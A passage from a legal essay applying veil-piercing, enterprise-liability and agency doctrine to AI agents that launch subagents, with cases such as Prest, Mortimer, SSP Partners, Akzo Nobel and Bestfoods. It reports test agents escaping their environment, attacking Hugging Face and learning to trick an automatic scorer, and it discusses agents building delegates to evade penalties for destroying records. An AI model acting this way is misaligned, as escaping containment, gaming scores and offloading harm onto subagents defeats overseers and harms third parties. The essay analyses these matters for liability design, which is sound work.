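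The duty must exist before the owner brings in the company. According to Lord Sumption, an owner who lets a company take on a liability from the start does nothing wrong, because that is what companies are for. Prest had behaved badly in many ways, but his companies had owned the properties since long before the marriage broke up, and he had aimed to protect his wealth and avoid tax. The court therefore refused to pierce the veil. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013) reports that Yasmin Prest still won because the court found that the companies held the seven properties in trust for her husband.

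Even this narrow principle is not secure. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2021) notes that the other judges in Prest discussed whether it should survive and whether it existed at all. In 2021, the same court considered schemes in which property companies used specially created companies to avoid business rates, a tax on commercial property. It rejected the argument for piercing the veil and, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), called the phrase a metaphor that tends to obscure more than it illuminates. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2021) attributes this rejection to the court's refusal to create a liability that would not otherwise exist. Setting up a company to avoid a future tax bill therefore did not justify piercing the veil.

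Olson would probably have done better under this rule. He had no earlier duty to pay for work that the contractors agreed to do for East Haven, so he was not evading a duty by leaving the debt with the company. The first work at the shopping centre might be different, because the contractors had agreed prices with Olson before he told them to bill East Haven.

The evasion principle also fits some creators better than others. An agent that is penalized for deleting needed records and builds a cleaner to delete them without the penalty is in much the same position as Lipman, because it was already subject to the penalty when it built the cleaner. A creator that was never penalized for lost records has no penalty to evade, however careless its cleaner is. The principle would therefore cover deliberate avoidance of a penalty, but it couldn't fix a penalty that left out the harm.

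### What courts do in practice

Thompson examined about 1,600 American decisions made up to 1985. He found that courts had pierced the veil in 40.18% of them, according to FBT Gibbons' *Alter ego piercing the mists of metaphor*. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, in *If the Veil Doesn’t Fit*, combined later studies with new data and found no significant downward trend. These rates don't measure how often the owners of failed companies pay, because many disputes never reach a written decision. Creditors with hopeless claims often don't sue, and owners with hopeless defences often settle.

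Thompson also found that courts pierced the veil more often in contract cases than in tort cases. This is surprising, because a contract creditor could have asked for a guarantee and an accident victim couldn't. Georgakopoulos's *Bankruptcy Veil-piercing* cites a study by Boyd and Hoffman with a similar result. Peter Oh's study of nearly 3,000 cases found that tort claims succeeded more often, but Macey and Mitts suspect this was because Oh had moved many contract cases into a separate fraud category.

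Macey and Mitts wanted to avoid such decisions about categories. They believe that courts pierce the veil for only three good reasons, whatever judges write in their opinions: to carry out the purpose of a statute, such as a hazardous waste cleanup law; to deal with owners who obtain credit by misleading people; and to divide a bankrupt company's assets fairly and efficiently. To test this, they collected 9,380 opinions. They read 1,000 and recorded only whether the court had pierced the veil, refused to, or merely mentioned the idea. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the result from the words of an opinion, and it was right about 77% of the time on opinions not used to train it. They applied the model to the remaining opinions and measured how strongly particular phrases were associated with the outcome.

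They compared the ten strongest phrases for each of their three reasons with the ten strongest for undercapitalization. The average strength was 1.62 for bankruptcy, 1.32 for statutes, 1.07 for misleading creditors and 0.44 for undercapitalization. A separate method, which groups phrases by how often they occur together, produced three groups that roughly matched the three reasons.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Many of the strongest phrases, such as those for workers' compensation and bankruptcy trustees, identify the type of lawsuit, and the court may have had some other reason for its decision. The low figure for thin capital may also reflect how judges write opinions. If they go through the same list of factors in every case, they will mention thin capital whether or not they pierce the veil, so the phrase won't predict the result even if the company's finances did.

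In *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Barnard and Oh (2026) report that they repeated the exercise with newer tools and found that capital and formalities, the two factors that Macey and Mitts had dismissed, were important. They classified 1,000 opinions by hand and compared three models: a copy of Macey and Mitts's model; the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was given none of the hand classifications; and a model that combined the predictions of the other two with further features of the text. They then used the combined model to predict the outcomes of 16,202 more opinions.

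Interactions between words and phrases, where the effect of one depends on another, mattered even more than any of the traditional factors. For example, thin capital might count for little if the owner dealt honestly with creditors, but for a lot if the owner had also been taking money out. Macey and Mitts's method can't represent this because it gives each phrase a single fixed weight. Barnard and Oh put the new model's accuracy at about 83% with the version of Claude they used in the main study. Like the earlier study, the new model analyses what judges wrote, which may differ from their actual reasons for deciding.

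In *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, Gevurtz (2025) asked whether courts had good grounds for their decisions. He reviewed more than 300 decisions in claimants' favor, issued over almost four years, and looked for two widely accepted grounds: deception of creditors and siphoning. In about three-quarters of the decisions, the court could rationally have found at least one of them.

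Gevurtz's two grounds overlap with what Macey and Mitts say about misleading creditors and about bankruptcy, but he has no separate ground for carrying out a statute. His result is also compatible with Barnard and Oh's. Siphoning leaves a company short of capital, and an owner who siphons may well ignore formalities, so capital and formalities could predict the outcome in a model even if siphoning justifies it. Barnard and Oh's result is harder to reconcile with Macey and Mitts's, since both studied how the text of opinions relates to outcomes. Barnard and Oh have the more accurate model and the larger set of opinions, so their finding on capital and formalities deserves more weight.

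### The charge of incoherence

Many scholars think that veil piercing has no consistent basis. Easterbrook and Fischel called it "rare, severe, and unprincipled", and Stephen Bainbridge proposed abolishing it. Part of the complaint is that calling a company an "alter ego" or a "puppet" declares the owner liable without explaining why. The vagueness also costs money. Macey and Mitts point out that clear rules would give creditors less reason to bring weak claims and owners more reason to settle strong ones.

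The best reply is that judges can decide cases well even when they explain them badly. If so, we should focus less on their metaphors and more on whether the outcomes fit the facts. Gevurtz's study supports this reply most directly, because it starts from grounds that critics and defenders both accept. But it leaves about a quarter of the decisions unexplained, and "could rationally have found" is a generous standard. It also covers only successful claims, so it can't show whether courts rejected claims from other creditors whom an owner had deceived.

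Sensible outcomes are also little help to an owner who wants to know the rule beforehand. Some vagueness may be worth keeping, because if the law set an amount of capital that guaranteed protection, owners would put in exactly that amount, however dangerous the business. But a designer who turns these tests into a penalty has to make them precise, because the creator needs a figure to compare with the points it would earn. Once it can calculate that figure, it can also look for a delegate that falls just short of triggering the penalty.

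## Enterprise liability across a group

Veil piercing can make whoever owns or dominates a company liable for its debts. An owner who expects this can split one business into several companies, with the valuable property in one and the dangerous work in another. If the second company injures someone, the money that could pay for the injury belongs to its sister company. Veil piercing between the two won't help the victim, because neither company controls the other. A court that accepts enterprise liability considers instead whether the companies were really one business. If they were, each may have to pay the others' debts.

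A creator could arrange its delegates in the same way. One delegate might delete files while another holds everything the creator earns, if the law lets AI-run bodies own property, as Arbel and colleagues propose.

"Enterprise liability" also has an older and broader meaning in tort law, that a business should bear the cost of the harm its activity causes even if nobody was at fault. This idea supports strict liability for defective products and is one justification for making employers pay for their employees' wrongs. It concerns whether anyone owes compensation at all, whereas the group version makes other companies in the group liable for a debt that one of them already owes.

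### The drunk driver and the liquor licence

In Mortimer v. McCool (2021), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered whether to accept the group version. Staff at a restaurant had served a visibly drunk customer, who then drove into Ryan Mortimer's car and caused severe injuries. Pennsylvania law makes the holder of a liquor licence liable for this kind of harm, and Mortimer won a judgment for millions of dollars against several defendants, including the licence holder, 340 Associates. But 340 Associates owned little of value besides the licence. A sister company, McCool Properties, owned the restaurant building and other real estate, so Mortimer tried to collect from it.

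Mortimer relied on five factors that a lower Pennsylvania court had described in Miners v. Alpine Equipment (1998):

1. The companies have the same owners.
2. The same people manage them.
3. Their businesses are similar or supplement each other.
4. The creditors are involuntary, meaning that they never chose to deal with the company that owes them money.
5. That company is insolvent.

Mortimer's case was strong on the last two. Mortimer became the bar's creditor involuntarily, after being hit by its customer, and 340 Associates couldn't pay. The liquor licence and the restaurant building also supplemented each other very well. The claim failed on ownership because two brothers owned 340 Associates, which held the licence, but shared McCool Properties with their father, who had no stake in 340 Associates.

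The father's share mattered because the court understood the route to a sister company's assets as triangular. Liability first goes up from the company that owes the debt to the companies' common owner, as in ordinary veil piercing, and then down from that owner to the sister company. The downward step reverses the usual direction, since it makes a company pay what its owner owes.

Suppose the property company is worth $900,000 and is owned equally by two brothers and their father, and the brothers also own the licence company. If a court takes the whole $900,000, it takes $300,000 from the father, whom the upward step from the licence company to its owners never reached. The creditor could instead try to collect only from the brothers' interests in the property company. But a court would first need grounds to hold the brothers personally liable, and having two companies is not enough.

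The court refused Mortimer's claim but didn't rule out the theory for a case with the right facts. The law firm Duane Morris calls the decision a clear change in Pennsylvania law, but notes that much of the opinion reaffirms the principles that protect companies' separateness. None of the five factors is about wrongdoing, so a court that applied them alone could make a well-run sister company pay even if nobody had misused either company.

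If two creators build a delegate together, the missing-share problem returns for any compensation paid from the delegate's assets. A side-effect penalty avoids this problem because a designer who deducts points from one creator for harm done by that creator's group takes nothing from the other creator. A group penalty can therefore cover delegates with several builders without taking an innocent party's money.

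### The Texas objection

The Supreme Court of Texas had rejected the theory thirteen years before the Mortimer decision. It held in *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong Inv. (USA)* (2008) that companies don't owe each other's debts merely because they belong to a single business enterprise.

The case began with a house fire that killed a five-year-old boy. His parents blamed a disposable lighter with a defective child-resistant mechanism. They sued SSP Partners, whose shop had sold the lighter, and Gladstrong USA, which had imported it, and each settled for $1.6 million. SSP then wanted Gladstrong USA to reimburse it. A Texas statute makes manufacturers reimburse innocent sellers, but Gladstrong USA had only imported the lighters. A Chinese factory had made them on instructions from Gladstrong USA's parent company, Gladstrong Hong Kong. SSP argued that the parent and Gladstrong USA were one business,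 so Gladstrong USA should bear the manufacturer's duty to reimburse.

This case involves both meanings of enterprise liability. SSP was exposed to the parents' claim under the tort meaning, because Texas makes sellers of defective products strictly liable. SSP then relied on the group meaning in its argument against Gladstrong USA.

The two Gladstrong companies were closely connected. All but one of their employees came from the same family, and the parent called the importer its "branch office". In *Texas High Court Rejects Single Business Enterprise Theory*, Brown (2009) adds that one person was president of both companies and controlled their decisions, and that the parent had supplied all of the importer's capital. Lower courts in Texas had decided such cases from lists of shared features for two decades. In 1996, one appeals court approved a list that included common employees, a common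 business name and the same telephone number.

The Texas Supreme Court thought these lists confused how closely the companies were related with whether anyone had misused limited liability. A shared telephone number is some evidence of a close relationship but almost none of misuse. Sharing offices, staff and accounts is not unfair in itself. Bloomberg Law's *I Am Not My Sister’s Keeper* (2013) quotes the court as saying that creating affiliated companies to limit liability while pursuing common goals "lies firmly within the law and is commonplace".

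The court also had reasons specific to Texas. It found that an early decision had misread the precedents behind the theory. It also thought a rule based on shared features was inconsistent with the approach of a state statute that required proof of actual fraud before shareholders or affiliates must pay a company's contract debts.

Its reading of its own precedent is open to question. In 1986, it had listed six grounds for disregarding a company, and it now said that all of them involved an unfair use of the company. Fraud and evading an existing duty plainly do, but another ground was that one company operated as a "mere tool or business conduit" of another, which sounds more like a description of their relationship.

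Brown, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, welcomed the decision because it made liability easier to predict. In *The Political Commitment of the Supreme Court of Texas to Protecting Controlling Equity Owners*, Ricks (2025) argues that the court protects controlling owners even where the law doesn't support it, and calls its reluctance to pierce the veil well known. But he doesn't infer a political motive when a decision is unanimous and has plausible legal grounds. SSP Partners was unanimous, and the distinction between closeness and misuse is more than plausible, so politics isn't needed to explain the decision.

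A better criticism concerns what counts as misuse. If the McCools had put the licence and the building in one company, Mortimer could have collected from the building. Splitting them between two companies reduced what an injured driver could recover, without changing the restaurant or the risk to other drivers. The Texas court regards this as the ordinary and lawful effect of limited liability. Someone who thinks owners shouldn't be able to transfer risk to strangers so easily may regard the split itself as the injustice. SSP Partners didn't really test that view, because the boy's parents had already settled and the remaining dispute was between businesses in the lighter trade.

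Other states fall between these positions. In *Pertuis v. Front Roe Restaurants, Inc*, South Carolina's highest court agreed with the Texas reasoning. It kept the theory but required evidence of fraud or fundamental unfairness resulting from the companies' connection, in addition to intertwined operations. In California, according to Advocate Magazine's *Cracking the corporate shell game to find deeper pockets*, companies form a single enterprise if they use integrated resources for a single business purpose. The justification is that people who run several companies as one shouldn't be able to insist on separateness when it helps them get away with fraud or other misdeeds.

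### The European economic unit

European competition law can hold affiliated companies liable without treating any of them as a sham. Its rules apply to "undertakings", and an undertaking can consist of several companies. If those companies form a single economic unit, the law attributes a violation to the unit, and the authorities can fine the companies within it.

*Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Communities, concerned a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin that farmers give to animals in feed. Companies in the Akzo Nobel group had helped fix prices and divide up the market. The parent company had not taken part, but it owned all the shares in those companies, directly or through other subsidiaries. The European Commission fined the parent and four subsidiaries €20.99 million, and could demand the full amount from any of them.

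A parent belongs to the same unit as its subsidiary if it exercises decisive influence over it. In a 2022 case note on a later judgment, Cauffman summarises the test as whether the subsidiary follows its parent's instructions in all material respects instead of deciding independently how to behave on the market. If the parent owns the whole subsidiary, the Commission doesn't have to prove that the parent gave those instructions. The court presumes that the parent used its influence unless the parent proves that the subsidiary acted on its own.

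Akzo Nobel argued that only influence over commercial policy in a narrow sense, such as prices and distribution, should count. The lower court disagreed and looked at all the economic and legal links between the companies. It also explained that the parent was liable because it was part of the undertaking that took part in the cartel, even if the parent itself had neither instigated nor joined it. The Court of Justice upheld the result.

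Treating the group as one also changes the maximum fine, which is 10% of the undertaking's turnover in the previous year. The Akzo Nobel group had a turnover of €13 billion in 2003, so its limit was €1.3 billion. The companies complained unsuccessfully that the fine was more than 10% of one subsidiary's turnover. A group therefore can't lower the limit by giving its riskiest work to its smallest company.

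Liability can also go down from parent to subsidiary. Between 1997 and 1999, Sumal bought two trucks from Mercedes Benz Trucks España, a subsidiary of Daimler. The European Commission later found that Daimler had taken part in a truck cartel. Its decision didn't name the Spanish subsidiary, but Sumal sued the subsidiary anyway. According to a press release, *The victim of an infringement of EU competition law* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021), a victim can sue a subsidiary over its parent's infringement if it proves that the two companies formed an economic unit at the time.

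Stibbe's *Landmark ECJ ruling* explains that a subsidiary can be liable for its parent's infringement only if they belong to the same group and the subsidiary's business has a specific link to the infringement, for instance because it sells the products whose prices the parent fixed. A Daimler subsidiary in an unrelated business would not be liable. The court also held that national law can't make liability depend on the subsidiary having controlled its parent.

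SSP had sought much the same result in Texas when it tried to make a subsidiary bear its parent's duty for products the subsidiary sold. Sumal could succeed on facts of this kind because competition law puts the duty on the whole unit from the start. But the European rule was made for cartels and similar infringements, so someone injured in an ordinary road accident can't assume that it applies.

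### What the versions ask about control and purpose

| Version | Connection between the companies | Control | Purpose or injustice |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Miners factors | Same owners and related businesses | Shared management | No wrongdoing listed |
| California | Integrated resources and one business purpose | People who run the companies as one | Separateness would protect misdeeds |
| South Carolina | Intertwined operations | Part of the evidence that operations are intertwined | Fraud or fundamental unfairness |
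| Texas | Not enough by itself | Not enough by itself | Misuse of the company |
| Europe, parent pays | One economic unit | Parent's decisive influence, presumed if it owns everything | None needed on the parent's part |
| Europe, subsidiary pays | One economic unit and a link to the infringement | Subsidiary need not control the parent | None needed on the subsidiary's part |

Like the domination test, the European test leaves open whether choosing a delegate's design counts as control. If a design counts as instructions given in advance, the careless cleaner follows them in all material respects, and its creator is responsible for the 40 lost records. If only orders given after launch count, a creator that gives none could rebut the presumption.

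Any test that relies on evidence of day-to-day control also discourages supervision. A parent company that inspects its subsidiary's safety records every week creates evidence of its own influence, which it could avoid by never looking. The presumption from ownership weakens this incentive, because the parent starts out liable whether or not it supervises. The equivalent for AI would be to presume that an AI and any subagents it builds are one unit, and to require more to rebut this than evidence that the AI did not communicate with them after launch.

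The Texas approach would depend on the creator's reasons. A creator might be misusing the arrangement if it gave its cleaner no assets in order to leave victims unpaid, but might not be if it only wanted a faster cleaner. Like the purpose test, this approach could justify an extra sanction but can't determine whether the lost records count against the creator at all.

### People who never chose to deal with the delegate

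The fourth Miners factor deserves more weight for AI delegates than it usually gets for companies. A voluntary creditor can charge for the risk of not being paid. Suppose a firm wants $900 for computing time and thinks there is a 10% chance that the delegate buying it will never pay. The firm can charge $1,000 and still expect $900 on average.

Strangers can't charge a business more in advance to cover the risk that it will harm them. Suppose a careless cleaner saves its owner $2,000 compared with a careful one, but has a 10% chance of destroying strangers' records worth $50,000, an expected loss of $5,000. If the strangers can claim only from the cleaner, which owns nothing, the owner gains $2,000 by using it. If they can also claim from the rest of the owner's business, the owner can expect to lose $3,000 overall, so the careful cleaner is the better choice.

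If a clinic hires an agent that builds a cleaner to empty the clinic's storage server, the clinic might be a voluntary creditor, since it could have asked who would pay for mistakes. Its patients would be involuntary creditors, since they may not even know the server exists. Claims therefore differ in whether the victim had a chance to bargain. Insolvency, the fifth factor, hardly distinguishes one cleaner from another because none of them has any money.

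The line isn't always clear. Sumal chose to buy its trucks, but it couldn't bargain over a secret cartel. The clinic may have agreed to let a cleaner delete files without learning that the cleaner wouldn't ask first. The test should be whether the creditor could have discovered the particular risk and acted on it, not just whether there was a contract. The public registry that Arbel and colleagues propose would help businesses do this, but it wouldn't give the patients any choice.

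Letting strangers claim from a sister company imposes a cost on that company's own lenders, who may have relied on its building or bank balance. But these lenders are voluntary creditors, so they can ask what the rest of the group does, charge more if the group's agents delete things without asking, and refuse to lend until the group builds more careful agents.

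## Direct liability and the law of agency

Veil piercing and enterprise liability both make someone pay another company's debt. A claimant needs neither if the parent company took part in the harm itself, or if agency law makes the parent liable for the acts of whoever did. In either case, the subsidiary remains a separate company.

### The plant near Muskegon

The leading American case on direct liability is United States v. Bestfoods, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1998. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Ott Chemical began making chemicals near Muskegon, Michigan, in 1957 and polluted the soil and groundwater, partly by deliberate dumping. In 1965, CPC International, which later renamed itself Bestfoods, set up a wholly owned subsidiary to buy the business. The subsidiary took over Ott's name and managers and continued polluting. Several of its officers, including the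 founder, Arnold Ott, also had jobs at CPC.

CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the buyer went bankrupt five years later. State officials then found thousands of drums of waste on the site, leaking and even exploding. The federal cleanup plan would cost tens of millions of dollars. In 1989, when neither Ott company existed any more, the government sued CPC and others to recover some of the money. It sued under CERCLA, a 1980 statute that makes whoever owned or operated a polluting facility pay for the cleanup. The statute's definition of an operator is circular, since it says only that an operator is a person who operates the facility.

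The trial court held CPC liable because it had actually controlled its subsidiary's business, choosing the directors and putting its own officials in senior posts. The appeals court reversed by seven votes to six. It held that a parent was an operator only if it ran the plant in place of its subsidiary or alongside it, in a sort of joint venture. Otherwise the government had to pierce the corporate veil, which it couldn't do because the companies had kept separate identities and CPC hadn't used the subsidiary for fraud.

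The Supreme Court disagreed with both. An "actual control" test is based on the relationship between parent and subsidiary, as veil piercing is, but doesn't require that someone misused the company. If shared managers were enough to make a parent liable, nobody would need to pierce the veil. Direct liability depends on whether the parent ran the facility, not on whether it ran the subsidiary. Running the facility means managing, directing or conducting operations that specifically concern pollution, such as disposing of waste or deciding how to comply with environmental rules. The operator needn't have any legal connection with the owner, so even a saboteur who sneaks in at night to release poison would qualify.

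The court used an example from the legal scholar Oswald to show that a parent company can have one kind of liability without the other. In the example, a parent observes every formality, shares no officers with its subsidiary and gives it enough capital, but supervises its disposal of hazardous waste every day. No court would pierce the veil, yet the parent is liable as an operator. A parent that dominates its subsidiary's finances and appointments but takes no part in its waste disposal isn't an operator, and is liable only if a court finds grounds for piercing the veil.

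### Officers with two hats

A company acts through people, and at Muskegon some officers worked for both companies. Courts presume that such officers wear their "subsidiary hats" when they do the subsidiary's work. The trial court overlooked this presumption and attributed everything these officers did to CPC. The presumption is strongest when an officer's conduct is normal, and it weakens as the conduct gets closer to plainly hurting the subsidiary while helping the parent. An officer of both companies who has the subsidiary store the parent's waste for free is probably acting for the parent, whatever job title appears on the order.

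The parent's own staff may also deal with the plant, since owners normally oversee what they own. The court accepted that a parent can monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its finances and capital budget, and set general policies without becoming an operator. The critical question is whether the staff's involvement in the plant is, in degree and detail, "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight".

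One CPC employee, G. R. D. Williams, may have crossed that line. He was CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs and held no post at the subsidiary, so he could only have been acting for CPC. The trial court found that he was heavily involved in the subsidiary's environmental problems and had told it how to respond to regulators. The Supreme Court thought this was enough to raise the question of whether CPC had operated the plant through him. But the trial court had given few details, and the parties disputed how much Williams had done, so the justices sent the case back to the lower courts to decide.

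If the storage server corresponds to the plant, the cleaner corresponds to the subsidiary. We would then ask how much the creator directed the deletion, and could ignore how much it dominated the cleaner. Giving the cleaner a budget and a deadline would be ordinary oversight. Leaving out the step where the cleaner asks before deleting is a decision about the dangerous activity itself, so it resembles Williams's instructions, except that the creator made it before launch. The court didn't specify in its definition of operating when the direction has to come, but it had no reason to consider a subsidiary whose conduct its parent could fix in advance. If such design choices count as operating, direct liability covers a creator that cuts off contact after launch, a case the domination test may miss.

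Other parts of the case fit AI less well. A cleaner may run on the same model as its creator, much as Arnold Ott worked for both companies, but the presumption about hats would protect no separate interests if the cleaner owns nothing. There is also no accepted norm yet for how an AI should supervise its subagents, so a court would have little to compare the creator's conduct with.

Unlike the actual control test, this rule doesn't discourage ordinary monitoring. But if a parent company sends an expert to take charge of a dangerous process, it risks liability it might have avoided by leaving the process to an incompetent subsidiary. A creator that stepped in halfway to correct its cleaner would face the same risk. The law of agency handles this better because it can hold a principal liable for failing to supervise.

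### Authority and employment

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, summarizes much of American agency law, and courts often follow it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses the Restatement as a guide to designing rules for AI, without claiming that it applies directly to AI programs. Under the Restatement, agency arises when two people, the principal and the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control.

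An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said and done. It can also bind its principal through apparent authority. Suppose a shop owner lets a manager order stock for years, then privately forbids orders above $1,000. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can still hold the owner to the manager's order for $2,000.

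Instructions always leave gaps. Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months with a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't say which website, what to sell or how to find customers, so the agent has to infer what the user would accept. Similarly, an instruction to empty a server doesn't obviously include permission to delete records that people need. A human assistant who knew about the records and deleted them anyway would probably have exceeded their authority.

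The employer could still be liable. An employee is an agent whose employer has the right to control how the work is done as well as what it should achieve. Employers are vicariously liable, even when they are not at fault, for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of employment, which broadly means while doing assigned work or something else under the employer's control. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the employer is liable even if it had told its drivers never to run red lights. It usually isn't liable if the driver had abandoned the route to visit a friend, because the visit didn't serve the employer's purposes.

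A person doing the careless cleaner's job would have acted within the scope of employment, because the job was to delete files. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face are harder to classify. Many joined in to learn how to trick the automatic scorer, which OpenAI can't have wanted, but they did so while taking tests that OpenAI had set. If they had been human employees, OpenAI could have argued that they were pursuing a purpose of their own.

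Someone who hires an independent contractor pays for a result and leaves the method to the contractor. The hirer usually isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs, although courts make exceptions, such as for especially dangerous work and for duties that the law doesn't let anyone delegate. If we applied this rule unchanged to AI, it would have the same fault as the penalties Armstrong examined. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that people who run AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control them.

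As a partial remedy, the Restatement also makes a principal liable if the principal's own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent caused the harm. Selection and training are forms of design control, so a principal can't escape this rule just by giving no orders afterwards. But the harm must have been foreseeable, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. A creator who hadn't tested the cleaner wouldn't be fully excused, because negligence, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness, depends on what the creator should have known.

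### When an agent appoints a subagent

An agent normally may not hand its task to someone else. The Restatement allows two exceptions, one when the agent reasonably concludes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal consents, and the other when the agent has to protect the principal's interests in an emergency and can't reach the principal.

An agent that appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Suppose a clinic hires a records firm, and the firm engages a clerk who shreds the wrong files. The firm is responsible to the clinic for the clerk's mistake. But if the clinic's personnel manager hires the clerk to work for the clinic, the clerk is the clinic's own employee, and the manager is responsible only for mistakes in hiring or supervision. An AI that launches a cleaner could resemble the firm, if it is passing on its own task, or the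 manager, if it is finding a worker for its user.

This arrangement works because each person in the chain can claim from the next, and the firm has money or insurance. A creator that owns nothing could not pay its user's claim, even if it were held responsible. Under the Restatement, a principal or agent must also be a person, meaning a human being, an organisation, a government body or something else with the legal capacity to have rights and obligations. AI programs currently lack that capacity, so the law treats the creator and its cleaner as things that some person or company has made or used, not as an agent and a subagent.

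This helps the victim in one respect, because the user can't argue that the creator was an independent contractor or that it had no authority to appoint a cleaner. But it also means the user can't be vicariously liable, since a program can't commit a wrong. The patients who lost their records would have to prove that a person or company was negligent, or rely on another rule, such as strict liability for defective products. Kolt cites another scholar, Chesterman, who calls agency law "actively unhelpful" for AI systems beyond their users' control, because it presumes that the AI itself is responsible.

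### The autonomy defence in California

A defendant might try to exploit this gap by saying that the AI did it. Air Canada made a similar argument in a small case about a chatbot. In 2022, the chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount later. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to ban such arguments, cites the case as an example and says that the committee knows of no defendant who has won with such an argument.

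AB 316, the ban on the autonomy defence that Yao describes, took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. It creates no new duty, and plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out.

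TechNet, a trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because they feared that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about what an AI did. The enacted text addresses this by expressly allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or entities. That is fair to defendants, but it lets them reuse many of the same facts. For example, a clinic that can't argue that its AI acted on its own when it built the careless cleaner can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the AI building one.

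The statute doesn't mention an AI that launches other AIs. If the cleaner caused the harm, the clinic might argue that it used only the creator and never developed, modified or used the cleaner. A court could reply that whoever uses the creator also uses whatever it launches, or that the two programs form one system. The statute defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system", which leaves room for the one-system reading. Either reply seems more sensible than letting a defendant regain the banned defence by adding a second program.

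The clause on comparative fault could matter more in future. A defendant can't shift blame to a cleaner that is neither a person nor an entity. But if the law recognised an AI-run company, such as the algorithmic corporation, the defendant could presumably point to that company's fault. Victims would be no worse off than they are now if the company could pay its share, but they might be if it had no money.

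### The case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack and other incidents. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped from their test environment.

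The complaint resembles a claim of direct liability in the Bestfoods sense because it focuses on how OpenAI ran the place where the agents worked. It doesn't depend on treating the agents as employees whose wrongs pass to their employer. In a passage quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Under this theory, it hardly matters which agent opened the message board or persuaded the others to join. The case could also examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, a question the independent investigators had agreed to leave out.

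OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Smalley reports that OpenAI told CNBC the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That would be a weak defence to negligence, because a danger known throughout an industry is easier to foresee, although common practice is some evidence of what reasonable care requires. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

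The ban on the autonomy defence may not matter much here. It covers AI that has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and it isn't obvious that this includes harm to the public when a state sues on the public's behalf. The state's claim that the attack was foreseeable matters whether or not the ban applies.

The penalty could depend heavily on how the court counts violations. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, and *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the whole July attack were one violation, they would owe $5,000 together. If each of the roughly 700 attacking agents counted separately, they would owe $3.5 million. The state says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing,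 but publicly disclosed only 27. The state also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and court orders to stop the practices. Those orders may matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

A public interest law nonprofit has filed its own suit over the attack in California state court. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that this suit also relies on what OpenAI knew, alleging that the company failed to rein in hundreds of agents it knew were out of control.

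Members of Congress have proposed changing the basis of liability. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan put forward the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Victims would then not have to prove what an AI was trying to do. But if one company's model launches a copy of another company's model and the copy does the damage, each developer could still say that the action belonged to the other's model.

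### Scholars on AI agents and their subagents

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin try to solve the problem of an agent that can't commit a wrong. According to Kolt, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) argues that courts can impose liability by ascribing intentions to AI agents or by applying objective standards of conduct. Using an AI agent in place of a human one shouldn't lower a person's duty of care. By the same reasoning, neither should their AI's use of a second AI. If a careful human assistant would have asked before deleting the records, the clinic should be liable when its AI's cleaner didn't ask, however many programs stood between the clinic and the cleaner.

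This approach avoids most of the difficulties with purpose, including the case of a creator that deliberately doesn't find out what its subagent will do. It is less helpful when no human assistant would have done anything comparable. We know roughly how carefully a person should choose one clerk, but people don't hire 1,000 clerks for a single afternoon's work, as an AI effectively can. A court would have to decide how much checking is reasonable at that scale.

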